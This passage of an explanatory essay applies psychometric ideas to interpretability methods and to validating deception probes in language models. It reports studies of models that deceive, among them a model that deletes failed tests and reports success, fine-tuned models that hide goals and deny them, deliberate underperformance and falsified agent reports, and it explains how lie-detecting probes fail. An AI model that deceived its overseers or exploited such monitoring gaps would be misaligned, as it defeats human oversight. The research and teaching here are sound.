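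Thomson concluded that Spearman's factor was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, replies that Thomson had only cut general ability into pieces, because if any element can help with any test, each element is already a small piece of general ability. The algebra partly supports Tredoux. A person's total over all 1,000 elements is a valid version of the general factor, since it correlates 0.63 with every test and the correlations between tests disappear, on average, when it is held constant.

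But Thomson and Spearman still disagree about what causes what. In Thomson's model, a girl who learns one new skill improves on about 40 per cent of the tests, so her total rises. In Spearman's theory, her general ability changes first, and this changes her scores on all the tests.

Tredoux also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would select the right elements for a task and coordinate them. That is fair, because Thomson came to defend his model as the more likely explanation, but the model only has to be possible to serve as a counterexample.

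### Abilities that help one another

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, the *mutualism* model. Abilities start out independent, but each one helps the others to grow. A child who reads well, for example, learns more mathematics from books. In a simplified version, each ability settles at the level

xᵢ = Kᵢ + m × (sum of the other abilities)

where Kᵢ is the level that ability i would reach by itself. Take four abilities whose K values are independent and equally variable across people. If m is 0.136, every pair of abilities correlates 0.40, and one factor with loadings of 0.63 fits again.

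| Mechanism | Source of the 0.4 correlation | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | One cause affects every test | Raising it by one standard deviation raises every test by 0.63 standard deviations |
| Thomson's elements | Every test uses a random 40% of the elements | Raising one element raises about 40% of the tests |
| Mutualism | Each ability adds 0.136 of its level to each of the others | Raising one K by 1 point raises that ability by 1.08 points and the others by 0.20 each |

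All three mechanisms predict the same correlations, so testing more people cannot show which one produces them. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) describes Thomson's and Spearman's models as "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page of research notes, suggests a possible way to distinguish a factor model from Thomson's sampling model. If there are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, whereas a large number of elements can produce expected scores anywhere. But this restriction disappears once the model includes the specific ability that Spearman gave each test. The interventions in the last column of the table are more promising, though psychologists can seldom carry them out cleanly, since teaching a child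 to read changes many things at once.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

A similar doubt applies to sparse autoencoders, PCA and any other method that decomposes the activations of one layer. These methods describe the statistical structure of the activations. Some of that structure comes from the input texts, and later layers may use only part of the structure. The methods can therefore find features of the activations that the model's computation does not rely on.

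Suppose a small network computes x² from a number x using ten hidden units, each equal to max(0, ax + b) with its own a and b. Its output is a weighted sum of the ten units. As x varies, the hidden activations trace a bent line through ten dimensions. PCA would return several directions that describe the line well, and an SAE would probably return more. But the output depends only on the single direction given by the output weights, and the activations alone are not enough to identify it.

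Patterns in the input data can also mislead an analyst. Suppose a network receives two numbers, and the second is always a complicated function of the first. The analyst would find this relationship in the activations even if the network treated the two numbers as unrelated.

One response is to give the method more information about the network. Researchers can train a dictionary to preserve the model's output as well as its activations, analyse several layers together, or decompose the weights directly. This would help with the x² network, where the output weights identify the right direction. But weights alone do not show what a direction means. Someone who knew every weight of a classifier would still have to look at its inputs to learn what it distinguishes.

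Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give a more philosophical reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study the same animal as a system of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Feature splitting would then matter less, since a coarse dictionary and a fine one could both be useful. But the directions that the x² network never uses would still fail this test, because changing the activations along them has no effect on the output.

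### Plausible explanations from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how much apparent structure remains when a network has learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and variance, and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether words marked in sample texts were the ones where the latent was active.

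For the largest model, the explanations scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. An overly easy scoring task does not explain this, because the explanations scored close to chance in a control where the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared.

The explanations of latents in the random networks could still have been correct. A random network passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a latent that does respond to the word "however". Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each latent responded to. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one word or a few, even in late layers, whereas in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Training had evidently changed what the SAEs found, but the usual scores barely reflected the difference.

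The result does not hold for every model. Explanations for the smallest Pythia model scored noticeably worse when its weights were random, and earlier researchers found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer transformers. SAEs also extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because many of its concepts, like its words, are rare.

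Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They fixed the SAE's directions at random values, fixed its encoder at random values, or required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on explanations (0.87 against 0.90) and on classifying texts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72).

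The restricted SAEs also did as well as unrestricted ones on a test of causal editing, which changes one attribute of an entity and checks that the others stay the same (0.73 against 0.72). Success at an intervention therefore does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own variables. However, the third kind of restricted SAE was not purely random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 left up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, so it could still learn a good deal.

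Good reconstruction is also a poor guide to whether an SAE has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were common.

### Ablation, patching and steering

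Researchers can alter a network's activations in three main ways. *Ablation* removes something and looks for a loss. For a direction v of length 1, the steps are:

1. Run the model on an input and record the output.
2. Run it again, but replace the activation h at the chosen layer with h − (v·h)v. This sets the score along v to zero. Many researchers use the average score instead, because zero may be an unusual value.
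3. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with random directions as a control.

If ablating v disrupts a behaviour but ablating random directions does not, the behaviour probably depends on what the model stores along v. If ablating v changes nothing, the model may still have been using it, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss.

*Patching* replaces part of the activation for one input with the same part from another. To find where a model stores the locations of landmarks, a researcher can:

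1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but substitute the saved activation.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component carries information that can determine the answer. To patch only one direction, the researcher replaces the Colosseum activation h_C with

h_C + (v·h_E − v·h_C)v

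where h_E is the activation for the Eiffel Tower. The score along v then comes from the Eiffel Tower, and everything at right angles to v still comes from the Colosseum.

*Steering*, which adds a multiple of v to the activation, shows that changing the activation along v affects the model's output, but the change may be larger than any that occurs in normal use. The size of the effect also depends on which output is measured. For instance, steering along truth directions has strongly affected models' verdicts about statements but only slightly affected their answers to questions.

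These methods can give different answers about the same model. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found this in models that reason in "latent thoughts", which are vectors the model feeds back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning. In one such model, Coconut, earlier researchers had found what looked like a search through several paths of a graph at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model without feedback.

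When they then removed the thoughts, Coconut's accuracy on the graph task barely changed (98.0 to 97.8 per cent), but its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. In a version of Coconut whose training stages they had partly shuffled, removing the thoughts raised accuracy on arithmetic from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent.

One might conclude that the shuffled model ignored its thoughts, but patching showed otherwise. Aswal and colleagues gave the model a different problem and inserted the thoughts from the original one. They scored the result as

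recovery = 1 − (distance from the original output after patching) / (distance before patching)

so that 1 means the patch fully restored the original output. Patching all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery of any part of the input they tried. The thoughts influenced the shuffled model's answers and, on balance, made them worse. Ablation shows whether a model needs something to do well, while patching shows whether that thing can affect its output.

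### The patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can also work by a route that the model never normally takes. The explanation involves two perpendicular directions. Activations vary along the *disconnected* direction without affecting later parts of the network. They hardly vary along the *dormant* direction, although changes along it would affect those later parts.

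Plot the disconnected direction horizontally and the dormant one vertically, and put two inputs at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Now patch from the first input into the second along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The formula gives

(1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The dormant value was 0 for both inputs but is −1 in the patched activation. The patch has turned variation that the network doesn't use into a signal that it uses.

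A network with three hidden units shows how misleading this can be. For an input x, its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output always equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. If the input is 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Patching from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, but this patch left that unit unchanged.

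Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and the text stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model typically favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word by odds of about 33 to 1. Earlier research had traced this preference to attention heads that pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant contribution from the MLP, the second module in layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 hidden coordinates but its output has only 768, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output.

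They used optimisation to find the most effective direction for patching in the MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the log-odds of the right name, where 100 per cent would eliminate the model's preference.

| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
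| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers could still find a direction that worked after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, although "disconnected" is defined less exactly there, as the part that three important attention heads do not read. The same geometry may explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing a layer that does not store it.

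Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the optimisation method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a genuine direction can fail the check in the second row of the table. In the three-unit network, everyone accepts (0, 0, 1) as the real route. But the output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so even the real route has a part that is disconnected from the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

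This depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Rescaling makes the problem disappear, because the patch then moves the output all the way to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the problem worse. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, since the network reads only one direction, so this check does not distinguish the two in the small network. The check in the third row does, because replacing the first two units together leaves the output at 1, which shows that neither unit normally carries the signal.

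Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time. In their own work, the success rate is often about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a task, so removing almost half of the log-odds through one component is a substantial effect.

The dispute is ultimately about rotation. If we choose different axes for the small network's three hidden units, the misleading direction becomes the real route, and the old route becomes a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but point out that the same rotation in GPT-2 would mix the MLP with the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between components meaningful because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs.

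They also concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that always cancel, and that the patch could disturb one of them. The result with random weights makes this unlikely, since it suggests that such directions exist whatever the MLP has learned. They advise searching in the residual stream, through which every update must pass, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

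### Readable, movable and used

These experiments support three different claims about a direction. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence allows. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. The table applies their main example, refusal, to the three claims.

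| Claim | Supporting evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is readable from the activations | A probe predicts refusals on new prompts | The model may not use the information |
| The model is movable along the direction | Steering or patching changes how often it refuses | The change may use a route that is normally inactive |
| The model ordinarily uses the direction | Changes of a natural size have an effect, patching the whole component agrees, and known components write and read the direction | Other routes may matter too, and new prompts may use them |

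Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention shows an effect on the prompts tested, but does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). They ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to estimate, which interventions would estimate it, and which rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish.

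They are also cautious about counterfactual claims, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with an altered activation, but she still has to know that her edit changed only the intended concept.

The third claim comes closest to realism about factors, but it is weaker than the claim that a direction stands for a *single* variable. In Thomson's model, suppose an experimenter raises all 1,000 elements slightly, so that their total rises by one standard deviation. Every test score then rises by 0.63 standard deviations, exactly as if general ability had gone up. Steering along a direction that adds up several narrower variables could likewise look the same as steering one general variable.

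To distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's theory, an experimenter would have to change the parts while keeping the total fixed. In Thomson's model, raising some elements and lowering others would change the scores on individual tests, while in Spearman's theory general ability and its contribution to every score would stay the same. A comparable experiment on truth would raise a neural network's score along a direction specific to definitions, lower it along one specific to ethics, and hold the general truth score constant. If the network's judgements about definitions and ethics moved in opposite directions, the general score could not be the only thing controlling them.

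## Testing whether an honesty probe measures honesty

Causal tests can show that a model uses a direction, but not what the direction represents. If steering along a supposed honesty direction makes a model admit more of its mistakes, the direction could represent honesty, caution, or obedience to an instruction to be candid. Psychologists have the same problem when they decide what a test measures, and the methods they developed for it in the 1950s apply to probes with little change.

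### Honesty, truth and their neighbours

Honesty depends on what the speaker believes. A model that repeats an outdated population figure says something false but may be sincere. If a model deletes the software tests it failed and then reports that all remaining tests pass, its report is true but meant to mislead. A perfect truth probe would flag the population figure and miss the misleading report.

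Researchers have tried to detect different things. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about *strategic deception*, meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes are false, whatever its motive. This does not include misleading truths, but a follow-up question can sometimes turn a misleading truth into a knowing falsehood. For example, a model that wants to hide that it deleted tests has to lie when someone asks whether it deleted any.

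A probe for either target could instead detect something that usually accompanies the target. The table lists each alternative with a case that would expose it.

| What the probe might track | A revealing case |
|---|---|
| Falsehood | An honest mistake |
| An instruction to lie | A lie that nobody asked for |
| Fiction or role-play | A short story that the user requested |
| Uncertainty | An honest guess |
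| Disagreement with the user | A polite correction of the user's error |

### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named attribute. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) explains their view that an attribute such as reasoning gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other attributes and to observable things. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores follow those relations.

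A small network of predictions about honesty might include these four. Honesty scores should fall when a model knows the answer and has a reason to hide it. They should stay the same when it makes an innocent mistake. If an answer scores low, the model should change it once the reason to lie is gone. Among equally honest answers, the score should not depend on how confident the model is. If a prediction fails, either the probe or the theory of honesty needs changing.

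Other psychologists defined validity differently. Borsboom, a realist about factors, required the attribute to be a real cause of the scores. Samuel Messick asked whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. For language models, Freiesleben prefers the nomological network because there is still only fragmentary evidence that they have something like reasoning as an internal attribute.

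A factor can be misnamed even when the statistics look good. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined factor models of language models' benchmark results and found that the dominant factor, which a researcher might call general ability, was largely a proxy for the number of parameters.

### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two attributes by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same attribute should agree across methods (*convergent* evidence), and they should agree more than measures of different attributes do (*discriminant* evidence).

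Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an honesty probe actually measures confidence. She trains one probe for honesty and one for confidence, and asks people to read the model's hidden reasoning and rate it for both. The correlations below are invented.

| | Honesty probe | Confidence probe | Honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence probe | 0.30 | | |
| Honesty rating | **0.70** | 0.20 | |
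| Confidence rating | 0.15 | **0.65** | 0.25 |

The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same attribute, and they are the highest in the table. The honesty probe correlates well with the honesty ratings and only weakly with the confidence ratings, which supports calling it an honesty probe. The correlation between the two probes, 0.30, is a little higher than the 0.15 and 0.20 between different attributes measured by different methods, perhaps because both probes respond slightly to something like answer length.

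A different set of invented results would defeat the honesty reading:

| | Honesty probe | Confidence probe | Honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence probe | 0.80 | | |
| Honesty rating | **0.35** | 0.30 | |
| Confidence rating | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.25 |

The honesty probe now correlates more strongly with the confidence ratings (0.60) than with the honesty ratings (0.35), so it mostly measures confidence. A shared method could explain the 0.80 correlation between the honesty and confidence probes, but not the 0.60, because people made the confidence ratings without seeing any activations.

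The comparison only works if the methods have different weaknesses. If the researcher had trained the honesty probe on the same people's ratings, a correlation of 0.70 might show only that the probe had learned their rating habits. And if both the raters and the probe classify role-play as lying, their scores will agree on those cases even though both are wrong.

### Equal accuracy, unequal purity

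Most papers on probes report accuracy or AUROC, which is convergent evidence only. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a short argument why even a perfect AUROC is not enough. Let T be the target and N a *nuisance*, a different attribute that may go along with it, and let each be 0 or 1. Compare two scores,

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, inputs with T = 1 get an s₂ of 1 or 1.9, and inputs with T = 0 get 0 or 0.9. Every positive example still ranks above every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But changing N alone moves s₂ by 0.9, almost as much as changing T does.

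To see how often this happens, Klein built 70 standard probes for each of four target-nuisance pairs in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, including differences of means and logistic regressions at seven depths. In the training data, the nuisance matched the target 90 per cent of the time. People or a language model then edited test texts to change only the nuisance, for example by swapping the pronouns in a biography, and two language models checked the edits.

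*Nuisance sensitivity* is the average change in the score after such an edit, divided by the difference in score between the two target classes. A value of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. The table includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
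|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service in restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion in product reviews | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion in product reviews | Words such as "I" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Two equally accurate occupation probes could thus differ more than fourfold in how much they responded to gender. Choosing the more accurate probe did not reliably reduce this sensitivity, since the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Convergent evidence did not help either, because all the near-best service probes responded strongly to edits that changed the opinion of the service, but their sensitivity to the food ranged from about −0.1 to 0.9 across models and training mixtures.

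The cause was mainly the training data. In ordinary product reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often whether they are pleased or not (68 and 66 per cent of the time). When the training set linked self-reference to negative opinions, the probes became sensitive to self-reference, with a median sensitivity of 0.12 to 0.17. They were less sensitive to negation (0.05 to 0.06), although negation is in fact associated with negative opinions.

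Training on *decorrelated* data, in which the nuisance is equally common in both classes, mostly removed the effect. The average shift stayed within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and self-reference. For the restaurant reviews it was as high as 0.28 in Qwen, partly because the directions for food and service overlap (cosine 0.65 to 0.83). Individual restaurant reviews also shifted more than the average, in which opposite shifts cancelled out.

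A researcher who cannot collect decorrelated data can still choose a better probe. Klein added candidate probes with the nuisance direction removed, then selected the probe with the highest AUROC on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree. This cut the sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34 for food and from 0.22 to 0.03 for gender in Qwen, and lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.007. Passing this check does not prove that a probe is valid, because a score that reversed the nuisance would also pass it perfectly. The check also requires the researcher to know which nuisance to look for. Klein did not study honesty, which has more possible nuisances and worse labels.

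### What deception probes have learned

In the training data for the best-known deception probe, intent to deceive always coincides with an instruction to deceive. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) presented the same factual statements after instructions to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two cases. They left out the last five tokens of each statement. At "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet said anything true or false, so the probe has to rely on something like intent. But in these data, a model told to be deceptive is also playing a role and following an instruction.

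The probe still worked on some quite different material. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It also describes later work in which such probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues then tested 2,000 variations of the recipe on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in the probes' AUROC, while the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens together accounted for about 6 per cent. They also used a set of lies about well-known facts, taken from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The original wording gave an AUROC of 0.374 on this set, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure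 raised the AUROC to 0.697.

They recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception an organisation worries about. Across ten data sets, the original wording averaged 0.689, the best single replacement 0.721, and the best wording for each data set 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because they picked each winner after seeing its test results. Probes trained directly on examples from a data set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Deception may be easy to read once the type is known, but the probes could equally have learned a nuisance feature specific to each data set, and Klein's results make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

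von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for specific nuisances. They asked three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the answers with those of the ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes separated the two well. But the false answers always followed a character prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt.

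Another test made following instructions conflict with telling the truth. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0 means the probe always scores the false answer as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
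|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, some with "not" | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

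The last row shows the researchers' own probe, which they trained with extra examples where the model is told to give wrong answers, so that only false answers follow the instructions. This applies decorrelated training to truth, and it worked as it had for Klein.

It is unclear whether the new probe measures honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even when the model is playing a flat-earther at the user's request. They do this for safety, since the user sees the same false claim either way. But an actor reciting a false line isn't lying in the ordinary sense, and a probe for deceptive intent might reasonably fail the test with the same character prompt. Failing the arithmetic test is harder to excuse, because that test involves no role-play.

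Other nuisance variables probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on the obedience test and two other tests, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

Looking for many deception features instead of one direction has not settled whether honesty probes measure honesty. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues reached more than 90 per cent accuracy on deceptive arguments in some models and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception. They removed one direction at a time, as Ying and colleagues did, so several of these directions may come from a single variable. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes sparse autoencoder latents labelled "deception" that failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying.

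### Measurement invariance

A test can measure the right attribute in one group of people and still mislead in another. To compare groups, psychometricians add an *intercept* to the factor model:

y = ν + λx + e

Here ν is the expected test score of someone whose factor score is 0, and λ is the loading. *Measurement invariance* has three main levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

- **Same structure.** The same tests depend on the same factors in both groups. This fails if a word problem measures arithmetic among native speakers but mostly reading among recent immigrants.
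- **Same loadings.** One extra unit of the factor adds the same amount to the test score in both groups, so λ is equal.
- **Same intercepts.** People with equal factor scores have equal expected test scores, so ν is equal too. If a translation happens to make a vocabulary test easier, everyone who takes it gains a few points, and comparing average scores across languages becomes unfair.

Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that measures of AI systems should also pass tests of invariance across populations and uses. For a probe, the "groups" are the different settings where a researcher applies it, and x indicates whether the answer is a lie.

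| Level | New prompts | Fine-tuned model | Realistic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | The new wording does not make the probe respond to another attribute | Training has not moved the signal to other directions | Unprompted lies use the same direction as instructed ones |
| Same loadings | Lies stand out from honest answers by the same amount | The gap is as large as before training | Lies in long tasks stand out as much as lies in short chats |
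| Same intercepts | Honest answers have the same average score | Honest answers have the same average as before training | Honest work on a long task scores like an honest chat |

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 for honest answers and 3 for lies, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers as lies. The researcher then uses the probe in a new setting with the same threshold.

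| Change in the new setting | AUROC | False alarms | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| The gap between lies and honest answers halves | 0.86 | 1% | 20% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

A shifted intercept doesn't change the AUROC, because lies and honest answers keep the same ranking. But the probe then either flags honest answers nine times as often or misses most of the lies. Readers can't see this in a paper that reports only AUROC for each setting.

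### New prompts

Prompts can break invariance even within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B on simple questions. After the model was told that it was opposite day and given two examples of reversed answers, false answers scored higher than true ones along that direction, so the loading had changed sign.

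The researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, which made the direction resistant to that trick. They also replayed longer conversations, including one in which the model had supposedly claimed to be a god. In that conversation, the direction's scores for general science questions hardly changed, but its scores for questions related to the conversation reversed. Someone who checked the probe partway through with "Can sound travel through a vacuum?" would have missed the reversal.

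A probe's direction can depend on the prompts used to produce it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. This concept differs from honesty, but researchers also use a difference of means to build truth and refusal directions. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put identical tasks inside all 36 combinations. When the wording stayed the same, directions from two halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37.

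Models are usually scored by how well a direction in their activations separates test prompts from ordinary ones. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in that score. For one way of announcing the test, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94, depending only on the wording of the ordinary prompts.

Noël applied generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues had developed to measure how much a score depends on the examiner's choices. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, the reliability of comparisons between these models was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited prompt wordings would raise it to 0.54. Researchers who want to compare the honesty of two models should therefore add more prompt wordings rather than more test items.

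### Fine-tuned models and realistic thresholds

Cooney's tests on models he had trained to lie illustrate how thresholds complicate the evaluation of a probe. He trained each probe anew on the fine-tuned model's activations, so the model's altered weights alone cannot explain a failure. The probe still had to generalize from lies that a prompt requested to lies that training had instilled. For the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, the median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing would score 0.50.

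The "Did you lie?" probe had the same AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. So the two probes ranked answers about equally well, and much of the difference in their balanced accuracy comes from where their thresholds fell. A strict threshold could lower balanced accuracy even if the intercept had not shifted. With bell-shaped scores and an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that allows 1 per cent false alarms catches only about 9 per cent of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. To tell a strict threshold from a shifted intercept, a researcher would need the average scores of honest answers in each setting.

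Small changes in how a threshold is set can also change a headline result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96 per cent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney found that their code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe averages those scores to classify a whole answer. After he corrected this, the share of lies caught in their role-playing data fell to 73.2 per cent.

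*AgentDecept* (2026) gives a similar warning for models that use tools. A probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The transcripts came from Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed them. The probe therefore cannot have detected Gemini's intent directly. It may be useful for detecting falsified text, but calling it a "deception probe" would be misleading.

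### Hidden goals

The most favourable evidence so far comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes on 163,016 conversations. In most of them, the assistant answers a question and then has to say whether its answer was accurate. Both the answer and the reply about it can be honest or false. "Yes, I answered accurately" is therefore only sometimes a lie, so a probe can't rely on that sentence alone. The team also balanced the labels and controlled for length.

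They tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each fine-tuned to have a hidden goal and deny it. An investigator asks each version about its own goal and about goals it does not have. This is a strong discriminant test because two versions may deny the same goal in the same words when only one is lying, so a probe cannot identify the lie from the wording or from the truth of some public fact. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 on two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that underperforms in mathematics.

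Seven of these versions came from Cooney, whose own probes had done poorly on trained liars. The larger, more varied training set may explain the improvement, as may the probes' use of several layers and many tokens. The test also made lies easier to detect, because it included only those a monitor had flagged from the model's written reasoning. The model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful detected lies as well as the probes did, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both.

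A probe might also respond to familiarity. Each version had trained on text about its own goal and not about the others, which could make its own goal stand out whether or not it was lying. One of the eight versions provides some evidence against this. It promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers, with a 2 per cent false alarm rate, and only 2 per cent of the denials to free users. If it were responding to familiarity with Bird Labs, it should have flagged the denials in both cases.

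Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right both times. But an auditor who spoke to the model only as a free user would have concluded that the model had no hidden goal.

### The shortage of verified lies

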